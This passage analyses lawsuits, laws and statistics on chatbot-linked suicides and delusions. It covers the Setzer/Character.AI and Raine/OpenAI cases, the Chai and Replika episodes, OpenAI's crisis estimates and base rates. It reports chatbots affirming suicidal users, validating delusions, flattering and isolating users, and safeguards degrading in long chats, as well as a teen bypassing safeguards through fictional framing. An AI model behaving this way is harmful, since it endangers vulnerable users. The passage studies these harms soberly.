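Unlike Sewell and the Belgian man, A.F.'s son was alive, so doctors could examine him and he could give his own account. His case also made it harder to treat Sewell's as a freak event. But the two complaints were not independent observations, because the same lawyers chose both cases and decided how to present them. Only similarities in what the two boys experienced count as evidence, not similarities in how the complaints were written.

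### The ruling of 21 May 2025

Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. When a company asks for dismissal this early, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Her *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) therefore made no findings about how or why Sewell died.

On free speech, Conway held that Character.AI could invoke its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law that barred some of its customers from buying. But the company still had to show that the characters' output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was at this stage. She objected that the company had cited things the courts protect, such as video games, without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. The Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas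 through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway also drew on an opinion by Justice Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave the decision to an AI.

Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, and the company could have raised the question again with better arguments. Several accounts made her decision sound more final. Courthouse News reported that she had said large language models are not speech, and Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law wrote that she had concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires.

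Conway's ruling on whether the app was a product was also narrower than the headlines suggested. She held that it was one "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged design defects included the lack of an age check, the missing tools for reporting harm, and human mannerisms such as "uhm". The sexual messages and the remarks about suicide were the most shocking evidence in the case, but they were content, so they gave the product claims weaker support. Conway linked them to the design by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Garcia would have had to prove that connection at a trial. A working age check would probably have made a difference, but it is much less clear that removing the mannerisms would have.

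Her other decisions were these:

- By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control, so they had a duty to take precautions. Conway inferred this from Garcia's allegations about what they knew.
- The claims against Google could continue, both as the alleged maker of a component and for allegedly helping Character.AI to distribute a defective product.
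- The claim of intentionally causing emotional distress failed, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell and not at his mother.
- The founders could renew their argument that a Florida court had no power over them, after 90 days in which Garcia's lawyers could gather evidence.

Free-speech groups objected to the decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called Conway's treatment of the First Amendment "cursory". The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from the digital-rights organisations CDT and EFF supported an immediate appeal. The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the decision would encourage more suits, and warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

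### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed "in principle", through mediation, to settle all claims, Dawn reported. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants, including both founders, had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The families in these suits alleged that the chatbots had encouraged emotional dependence, self-harm or violent thoughts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. The parties did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, JURIST reported.

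Because the case was settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death. A trial could have brought out the complete chats, including the original versions of the edited messages, along with his medical and school records. Experts for both sides could have examined them and faced questions, as the psychiatrists did in Chail's case. We can't infer from the settlement who would have won, because a company may pay to avoid legal costs and months of damaging publicity as well as a bad verdict, and a family may accept because it can't face a trial.

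The agreement also meant that no higher court would decide in this case whether a chatbot's output is speech or whether a companion app is a product. Conway's ruling remained one judge's preliminary view, and other courts were free to disagree.

### Why this case stayed in the news

By the time Garcia sued, the Belgian case had largely faded from public debate. That wasn't because the evidence was worse, since La Libre's reporter had read the man's logs and the chatbot's messages were just as disturbing. But after the first weeks almost nothing new came out. The lawsuit kept producing events for journalists to report. Tech Policy Press and the court papers give these dates:

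| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues |
| 9 November 2024 | Her lawyers file an amended complaint |
| 24 January 2025 | Character.AI asks for dismissal |
| 28 April 2025 | Both sides argue before Conway |
| 21 May 2025 | Conway rules |
| 1 July 2025 | Sewell's father joins the suit |
| 19 August 2025 | Shazeer again asks to leave the case |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
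| 7 January 2026 | The parties announce a settlement |

The lawsuit also put documents on the public record. Reporters could quote Sewell's chats from a court filing, while anyone checking the Belgian story depended on a few lines in one newspaper. Reporters also had Sewell's real name and date of death, and knew which app and character he had used. The company had to answer the allegations in court, so each new filing brought a reply and often a new dispute.

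One such dispute was over Sewell's final messages. Garcia told the senators that her lawyers had reviewed what he said in his last minutes, but that she had not been allowed to see it because the company claimed the messages as "trade secrets". She had less access to her son's conversations than the Belgian widow, who had found her husband's on his own devices, but the dispute gave the public another reason to pay attention.

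She was also a determined campaigner who spoke under her own name and, as a lawyer, could explain the case herself. Tech Justice Law lists a *Time* profile of her as an activist, along with reports by *The New York Times*, the BBC and *The Guardian*. Its lawyers credit the suit and her advocacy outside the courtroom with starting a reckoning over manipulative chatbots. They have an interest in presenting their case as a turning point, but lawmakers later cited it when they wrote new rules.

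Garcia told the senators that she had since spoken with parents across the country whose children had come to harm through chatbots, and that her son's was "not a rare or isolated case". Her conversations can't show how common such harm was, because parents with similar stories were the most likely to contact her, but they could reveal cases that would otherwise have stayed private. Parents who recognised the story could now contact a named family and a law firm, whereas La Libre's readers had only two pseudonyms.

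## The cases are joined, first as a companion-app problem and then as a chatbot problem, 2025 and 2026

On 19 February 2025, four months after Garcia sued, the US Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on children's safety online. Senator Alex Padilla of California then sent a written question to Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of online abuse. He asked about "character-based AI chatbot apps", which he called an "emerging consumer product category", and wrote that at least two people had died by suicide since 2023 after extensive conversations with chatbots.

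The count matched the publicly known cases, those of the Belgian man and Sewell Setzer, but it was too low. Juliana Peralta had died in November 2023, and her case was still private.

In her reply to *Questions for the Record from Senator Alex Padilla*, Goldberg (2025) argued that the law should treat these apps as commercial products and hold both their makers and the app stores responsible for releasing dangerous ones. She thought Section 230 did not protect the makers because their own software wrote the messages. She also doubted that parental controls would carry over well from social media, since children tell a companion their secrets and a parent reading those chats would intrude more than it would on social media. She discussed the apps as a category and did not discuss either death.

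### The letters to three companies

On 2 April Padilla and Senator Peter Welch of Vermont wrote to the heads of Character.AI, Chai and Replika about what they called an "emerging application category". In the letter to Chai's William Beauchamp, the senators explained how they thought the harm came about (Office of Senator Padilla, 2025). They wrote that the apps give users "synthetic attention", such as expressive messages, agreeable replies, generated selfies and voice calls, and that this had led to "dangerous levels of attachment and unearned trust stemming from perceived social intimacy". Users who trusted a chatbot then told it about their moods and relationships, and sometimes about wanting to die, which it was "wholly unqualified to discuss".

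The senators went further than counting deaths by proposing a common cause. If they were right, any app that offered the same kind of attention would put some users in the same danger. Belgian academics had made a similar argument about emotional manipulation two years earlier, but now two members of a national legislature were putting it to the companies. The senators cited no research for it. They wrote that the harms were "not speculative" and offered the two suicides as proof, though no one had shown that a chatbot caused either.

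They also distinguished these products, which dealt with users "on an emotional level", from earlier conversational AI, which they wrote had helped people with practical tasks. They were worried mainly about minors. The Belgian man had used a product of this kind, but he was an adult, and the letter barely refers to him. Beauchamp read about a 14-year-old who had used a competitor's app. The Belgian man, who had used Beauchamp's own app, was presumably the other of the "at least two".

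Neither that letter nor the press release, Office of Senator Welch's *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (2025), mentions Replika's users of February 2023. The release mentions recent consumer complaints against Replika and Chai instead. Replika seems to have been included in the category because of the kind of product it was, not because of what had happened when it removed erotic roleplay.

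The senators asked about safety measures, training data, safety staff and the wellbeing of moderators. They did not ask how many users talked about suicide or were known to have died. Without those figures, nobody could say whether two deaths among tens of millions of users were many or few.

### Delusions and general-purpose chatbots

That same spring, people were becoming ill after long conversations with chatbots that were not marketed as companions. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England. He started using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to look for ways to make money from home. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time about God and quantum mechanics, and it praised even his wildest ideas. He became convinced that it was alive, and he stopped sleeping. In April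 2025 he entered a psychiatric hospital under the Mental Health Act.

Jim had been diagnosed with ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, and he had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties, but he had never been psychotic. His doctors now believe that his extended use of the chatbot brought on the episode. They took months to make the connection, and in the meantime the hospital let him keep his devices and he kept messaging Grok. Jim had suspected the chatbot from the start but couldn't make himself understood. After he recovered, he found an article about Etienne Brisson, a Canadian who was setting up a support group called The Human Line for people with similar experiences, and told his mental health worker what he had learned.

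One published case had helped to identify another, which had not happened after the Belgian man's death. Publicity can also mislead, because doctors and patients who have heard of "AI psychosis" may see it in episodes that had other causes.

On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it warmer and more likely to agree with users. When a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, the model congratulated the user. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that the model had encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive behaviour. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, regards this period as the clearest evidence yet that companies can shape what their users believe.

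Researchers could in principle have compared users before and after the update, as with Replika's update in 2023, but The Observer gives no such comparison for psychiatric illness. The update also can't explain what happened to Jim, who used a different company's chatbot.

Pollak and his colleagues later described in *The Lancet Psychiatry* how these cases commonly develop. People begin with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, and move on to personal or philosophical subjects, where it keeps confirming what they think. If that is right, a user can turn an assistant into something like a companion without anyone writing a persona for it. The practical help and emotional conversation that the senators distinguished would then be two stages of the same chat.

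### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April, aged 16, two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. So if the model contributed to his death, it was a version that OpenAI had considered normal.

The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within a few months was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. According to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT became a confidant*, they blame its constant availability, emotional language and memory feature for the intimacy that developed. They also allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and presented itself as the one who really knew him.

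OpenAI denies responsibility. In its response that November, it argued that Adam had been thinking about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards by pretending to write about a character, and that he had broken its terms of use. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted.

*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, an Ars Technica article, reported the parents' own count, an allegation that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam. Both counts could be accurate, since a message that recommends a helpline usually mentions suicide too. Only the full conversations could show which kind of message was more common, and when.

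Like Garcia's, the allegations describe a teenager who confided in a chatbot for months, a chatbot that answered as an intimate friend, and parents who learned how far this had gone only after he died. But Adam was using the best-known assistant in the world, which he had first used for help with homework, rather than talking to a fictional girlfriend on a roleplay app.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

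In a blog post published the same week as the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the company wrote, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time it may give an answer that violates its safeguards.

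This is to be expected of a language model, since after thousands of messages much of the text in its context is its earlier exchanges with the user. The safeguards are therefore least reliable for the heaviest users, and a short test can miss the problem. On the day the Raines sued, *Psychiatric Services* published a study of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude respond to queries about suicide. AP (2025) reported that the chatbots generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. Even a perfect score on such questions would have been little evidence of how they respond after a thousand messages.

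OpenAI's first remedies were parental controls, introduced in September 2025, and a plan to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it had found to follow safety guidelines more consistently. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries intended to help ChatGPT detect risks that only become clear over time, which it still called "a difficult, long-term challenge". The industry already had this problem in 2023, when Chai's reward model mostly used about the last 200 words of a conversation.

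### A state senator joins the two groups

The day after the Raines sued, California state senator Stephen Padilla (not the US senator who had written to the three companies) wrote to his colleagues about Adam. His letter, published by the California State Senate (2025), compares Adam's conversations to "those seen with companion chatbots". He wrote that "Adam's story is not an isolated one", then told Sewell's. He also quoted OpenAI's admission about long conversations.

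Padilla was seeking votes for SB 243, his bill on companion chatbots, which Garcia had already campaigned for with him twice that year. Padilla argued that the bill must keep covering general-purpose models which, "while not marketed as companions, are regularly used as such". The two US senators had defined the problem by contrast with practical assistants 147 days earlier. Padilla replaced their test of what a company builds with one based on how people use it.

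Padilla's letter was advocacy, and Adam's death was very useful to his bill. He stated as fact that ChatGPT had coached Adam, although this was an allegation made only a day earlier. But people's use of ChatGPT for companionship was enough to justify changing the definition, whether or not the Raines were right about the cause of Adam's death. OpenAI would soon start to measure that use.

### Laws, an inquiry and a ban

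Over the next ten weeks, American officials and one company acted on several versions of this wider category.

| Date in 2025 | Event | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to provide information | Chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers |
| 13 October | California's governor signs SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship |
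| 28 October | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act | A ban on AI companions for minors, and age checks for chatbots more generally |
| 29 October | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | Every character on its app |
| 5 November | New York's law on AI companions takes effect | Systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship |

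In April the US senators had written only to companion-app companies, but most of the companies on the FTC's list were known for assistants or social networks. The list was Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Of the three companies the senators had written to, only Character.AI was on it. Replika and Chai, whose users had been at the centre of the first two episodes, were not. The FTC asked, among other things, how the companies tested their chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from users' engagement. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

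New York had passed its law that spring, before the Raine case. It defines a companion by its design, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks about feelings unprompted and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. California's law defines one by what it is capable of, so it can cover a general assistant, though it exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service. Both states require a company to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Chai had none in March 2023 and, according to the lawsuits, Character.AI had none when Juliana and Sewell died. California also lets people who are harmed sue the company, as Padilla had wanted.

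Character.AI's ban was the most drastic of these measures. After Garcia sued, the company had added a helpline notice and other safety features, on the assumption that it could make the conversations safe for teenagers. Now it barred them from open-ended conversation with any character, treating the type of product as the hazard. For teenagers attached to a character, though, the ban was also a sudden loss like the one Replika's users had suffered. Character.AI gave them about four weeks' notice and limited their chats to two hours a day at first, then gradually less, whereas Replika had given no warning.

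### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave figures for how many ChatGPT users were in distress, but only as percentages. The senators had not asked the companion apps for such figures about their own users. The Decoder converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, using a total of about 800 million weekly users.

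| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs, and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

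One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap. The total could be as low as 1.2 million people if the rows overlap as much as possible, or close to 3 million if no user appears twice.

Each figure is also very sensitive to mistakes by the software that looks for the signs. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 800,000 of the 800 million users were really planning suicide, and that the software found 90% of them and wrongly flagged just one in a thousand of everybody else:

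$$0.9 \times 800{,}000 = 720{,}000 \qquad 0.001 \times 799{,}200{,}000 \approx 799{,}000$$

More than half of the people it flagged would not be planning suicide. These error rates are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its own. The company warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. A member of its advisory council on wellbeing told The Observer that the council did not know how OpenAI had arrived at the psychosis figure.

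The estimates established that conversations involving psychosis or suicidal thoughts were routine for a general assistant, even if they made up a tiny share of its traffic. The two deaths in the senators' letters had given no indication of how many such conversations there were. The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused harm, because some people in any population of 800 million are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and many of them will mention it to a chatbot they use every day.

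OpenAI also reported improvements. It used automatic scoring on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and found that the new version of GPT-5 followed company guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

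Perhaps the most telling change was that OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for every future model. Emotional dependence had been a concern about apps like Replika, and now the largest maker of assistants tested for it alongside suicide and self-harm.

By then, OpenAI had already tried to replace GPT-4o with a less flattering model, but users who had grown attached to it protested so fiercely that the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and according to The Observer, some users held a funeral. Their grief was much like that on Replika's forums three years earlier, although OpenAI had not designed GPT-4o as a partner.

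### Soares and the problem of control

On 8 September, The Guardian reported that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw Adam Raine's death much more broadly, as a warning about AI more capable than humans (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). His organisation warns that such systems could escape our control, and he had just co-written a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

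Soares said that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to drive a teenager to suicide, yet the model behaved that way. He concluded that developers can't keep an AI "directly on target", and that small differences between what they ask for and what they get matter more as the system grows more capable. He therefore saw Adam's case as "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic", as quoted in Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025). He called for a global ban on progress towards superintelligence. On this view, this kind of failure has little to do with companionship, and chatbots are simply where the public first saw an AI behave in a way its developers did not intend.

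One difficulty is that the argument assumes the Raines' main allegation is true. Another is that the parents blame decisions by people, alleging that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and loosened its safeguards to keep users engaged. If so, the company got roughly what it had optimised for, and the remedy might be liability or regulation instead of a halt to more capable AI. Soares could reply that a developer who trains for engagement and gets a model that isolates a suicidal boy has still not got what it wanted, which is the same problem in another form.

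Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, later had five chatbots talk to a simulated vulnerable user who became steadily more delusional. The results, which The Observer reported in April 2026, count against the simplest version of Soares's claim that such failures get worse as models improve, although Nicholls was not answering him. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions and sometimes added to them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a newer model than the company's GPT-4o, responded safely throughout. Their responses improved as the conversation went on, because the additional context helped them recognise a user in crisis.

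But Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were also much newer than GPT-4o, so general progress did not fix the problem, and developers had to work on it. Soares worries about systems whose first serious failure leaves developers no chance to correct it. A test of five chatbots can't settle whether he is right, but it does suggest that a company can reduce the behaviour seen in the Raine case once it knows about it.

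### One court proceeding for many kinds of harm

In November 2025 seven more families sued OpenAI. They worked with the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, the two groups that had represented Garcia. The lawyers who had shaped the Character.AI cases now took much the same approach to ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the theory in Raine as strict liability for a product that was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. That approach had become more promising in May 2025, when Conway's preliminary ruling treated Character.AI's app as a product for some of Garcia's claims.

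A California court put twelve of the cases into a single proceeding in February 2026, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the court's order, lists Raine alongside a suit by First County Bank, the executor for a woman whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his paranoia. Like the Chail case, the bank's suit concerns danger to people other than the user.

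The proceeding also moved the focus away from children. Five of the first eight cases were over deaths, and the dead were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 years old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Only two of the five were minors, the group the senators had focused on in their letters of April 2025.

Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* notes that the court found "common questions of law and fact" in the cases. That finding is a reason for one judge to manage them together, but it does not settle whether ChatGPT caused any of the harm. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks the public to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

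By this time, similar cases involved other companies. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google in early 2026, alleging that Gemini had drawn his son into a delusional world and coached him through suicide. In April The Observer counted at least 26 lawsuits or reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm involving OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. The Human Line had collected another 376 self-reported accounts of psychiatric emergencies.

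### Where the boundary stood in late 2026

Legislators had still not settled on one definition. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed rules for chatbot providers because children were relying on AI for emotional support and companionship, Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reported. A month later, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill specifically on companion chatbots, which would bar them from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety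 Rules Advance in US Senate*, noted that the House had passed a weaker version, so the two chambers still had to agree.

The states did not wait for them, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported. By August, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from a Washington technology think tank, warned of moral panic. Ambrose argued that every new technology prompts legislators to protect children, and that many of these bills copied ineffective ideas for regulating social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She preferred parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. She objects more to the remedies than to the evidence, but her warning is a reminder that a few well-publicised cases can lead to many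 bills.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix pointed out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states shared the same lawyers and that large passages of the suits were identical, so these were hardly eight independent judgements. Many of the claims also resembled earlier ones against Meta.

Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers allege that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco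 Courtroom*). The lawyers' summary does not describe a romance or a fictional character, and this death does not obviously have the same cause as Sewell's, although the Social Media Victims Law Center is involved in both cases.

By 1 December 2026 the San Francisco proceeding had grown from 12 lawsuits to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether OpenAI was liable in any of them.

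## Whether the early cases were one kind of failure, and what they could prove

A court can manage 33 lawsuits together because they raise similar legal questions, even if something different went wrong in each. To count as one kind of failure, the three early episodes would need a common cause that someone in 2023 could have used to predict where the next case would occur. The table compares the episodes on the points relevant to that test. The entries for Sewell Setzer rest largely on his mother's allegations, which no court tested.

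| | Replika users, February 2023 | Belgian man (Chai) | Sewell Setzer III (Character.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Mostly adults | Thirties | 14 |
| Earlier vulnerability | Mostly unknown | Two years of worsening climate anxiety, occasional visits to a psychiatrist | Unclear; anxiety and a mood disorder diagnosed after he joined |
| Length of use | Varied, years for some | Six weeks | Ten months |
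| Attachment | A partner or spouse for many | A confidant he turned to morning and evening | In love with a fictional character |
| What the chatbot wrote | Turned down sexual and some affectionate messages | Professed love, promised a life together in paradise, asked if he still wanted to join it | Allegedly kept returning to suicide, and encouraged him when he wrote of coming home |
| Change just before the harm | The company removed erotic roleplay | None known | His parents took away his phone |
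| What the company changed afterwards | Restored the feature for older users | Added a helpline notice | Added a helpline notice, later barred minors from open-ended chat |
| Type of harm | Grief, some reports of suicidal thoughts | Death by suicide | Death by suicide |
| Quality of evidence | Thousands of forum posts and several surveys, no health records | One reporter read the logs and printed a few lines | Chats and a journal quoted in court filings, no trial |

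The main difference between Replika's users and the other two is that Replika's users were hurt by a change to the software, after which their companions stopped giving them what they wanted. As far as anyone knows, the other two chatbots kept behaving as they had before. If they contributed to the deaths, they did so through replies that the users welcomed.

### A chatbot that affirms a wish to die

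One way to group the cases is by what the chatbot wrote. In one group, the user said he wanted to die and the chatbot went along with it. This group includes the two suicides but not Replika's users, whose companions had turned them down.

How well the cases fit together depends on what counts as a chatbot going along with a user. In the last exchanges with the man and the boy, both chatbots continued a story in which the user would soon be with them. Neither chatbot plainly told the user to die, and the replies were dangerous only because of what the user meant by being with them. If such replies count, Jaswant Singh Chail's conversations with Sarai also belong in the group, which then covers three companies. Juliana Peralta's case fits less well. Her parents allege that the chatbot listened kindly and never pointed her to help, which is a failure to act. Counting such omissions would bring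 in nearly every chatbot without a check for suicidal messages.

In April 2023, this grouping would have supported a clear prediction that any companion app without such a check would sooner or later play along with a suicidal user, whatever model it ran on. The prediction was easy to test, and Character.AI was the obvious app to try because it was already popular and also relied on characters made by its users. De Standaard had already tested Chai, and its conversation with the chatbot Shirley hints at the cause. Shirley suggested that the reporter resign, then become a criminal, then kill someone, and only after that turned to the reporter's own death. The chatbot kept producing the next dramatic line, whether or not it involved suicide, so it would probably play along with violence and delusions too. A tester who looked only for suicide would have missed that.

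The prediction held up fairly well, since a Character.AI character did just that when Garcia's lawyers tested the app in June 2024. But the grouping predicts only what a chatbot will write, not how often a death will follow, and it would not have led anyone to expect grief over a software update.

### Dependence on whatever the chatbot does next

The cases can also be grouped more broadly, by the user's dependence on the chatbot. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort every day is vulnerable to whatever it does, whether it turns cold, agrees with a terrible idea or disappears. This fits all three episodes and also accounts for Sewell's distress after he lost his phone.

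Somebody could have formed this grouping in 2023 from a single update. It would have predicted distress whenever a company changed, restricted or closed a companion, with the most attached users suffering most. It would also have predicted the same reaction to changes in an ordinary assistant if people grew attached to it. Both predictions came true, the first in the long list of later disruptions that Do and colleagues compiled and the second in the protests over GPT-4o.

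Dependence explains deaths much less well. If roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, the group at risk numbered about a million people in early 2023, and nearly all of them came to no known serious harm. Thirty of the students in Maples and colleagues' survey credited the app with keeping them from a suicide attempt. An explanation that applies equally to users whom the app hurts, comforts and saves gives a regulator little to act on. To be testable, it would have to state how much dependence leads to how much harm, for example that people who use an app for three hours a day are twice as likely as light users to need emergency care after an update. The companies had data on hours of use but lacked the data on hospital visits needed to test such a claim.

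Some evidence suggests that the two groupings are connected. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly from GPT-4o. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot presented itself as sentient, it was more than 50% longer. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Affection may therefore keep people in the long conversations where safeguards work least well. The data also fit the reverse explanation, that people who were going to talk for hours anyway are more likely to end up expressing romantic interest.

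On this evidence, the three episodes look like two kinds of failure with a shared precondition, dependence on a chatbot. That dependence made Replika's users vulnerable to a loss, and it may have made the Belgian man and Sewell vulnerable to a chatbot that agreed with them. The events of February 2023 showed how attached people could become, but they gave little warning of what Chai's chatbot would write to a suicidal man.

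### How many deaths to expect by chance

Neither grouping shows that companion apps made suicide more common. For that, one has to know how many users would have died anyway, which is the base rate. Suppose an app has 5 million users, and 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year:

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 450 \text{ a year} \qquad 450 \times \frac{42}{365} \approx 52 \text{ in six weeks}$$

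Even if Chai had no effect, about 52 of its users would die by suicide in any period as long as the Belgian man's use of the app.

The rate is a reasonable world average. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the World Health Organization's figures as 9.0 per 100,000 in 2019 and 8.9 in 2021. A separate estimate, in *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021*, is also 9.0 for 2021, with a range of 8.3 to 9.6. Across that range, the yearly total would vary only from 415 to 480.

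A bigger problem is that an app's users don't represent the world's population. Men accounted for 519,000 of the 746,000 suicides in that second estimate, so an app popular with men would have a higher base rate, while one popular with young children would have a much lower one. Lonely people may also be more likely to download a companion. If Chai's users already had twice the average suicide risk before they opened the app, the expected number of suicides among them would be 900 a year.

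The number of users is even less certain. It comes from William Beauchamp of Chai, who told Vice in March 2023 that the app "currently has 5 million users". It is unclear from the article whether he meant all registered users or only active ones. Chai's engineers counted 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, so at most about half a million people were active that day. With 500,000 users, the expected number of suicides falls to 45 a year, or about five in six weeks.

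The gap is even wider for Replika. According to Moore and colleagues, its parent company reported more than 40 million users in 2025, whereas De Freitas and colleagues put the app's active users at 2.5 million in 2024. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, we would expect about 3,600 suicides a year among the larger group and 225 among the smaller. Active users are the right number for judging the app's effect, because if someone tried it once in 2019 and died in 2025, that death is not evidence of its effect.

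But most of these people would leave no long conversation behind, and the Belgian man did. Chai's figures allow a rough estimate of how often that would happen by chance. About 1.2% of its conversations had more than 500 messages. If the same share of users had one that long, then even if the app were harmless, about one user every two years would die by suicide and leave such a conversation if Chai had 500,000 users, or five a year if it had 5 million. The true number is probably higher, since one person can have several conversations and the heaviest users may well be the loneliest. One such death in early 2023 was therefore no evidence that Chai's users were dying more often than other people, though a higher rate couldn't be ruled out because nobody had looked for other deaths.

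### What a count could have detected

If researchers had followed 1 million active users for a year, they would have expected 90 suicides at the same rate, but the count would vary by chance from year to year. For rare, independent events, the typical variation (the standard deviation) is roughly the square root of the expected number, here about 9.5. In 95 years out of 100, the count would fall within about two standard deviations of 90, or between 71 and 109. Researchers would normally treat only a count outside that range as a sign that something had changed.

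| True effect of the app | Expected deaths | Chance of a count above 109 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | About 2% |
| 10% more suicides | 99 | About 15% |
| 30% more suicides | 117 | About 75% |
| Twice as many suicides | 180 | Nearly 100% |

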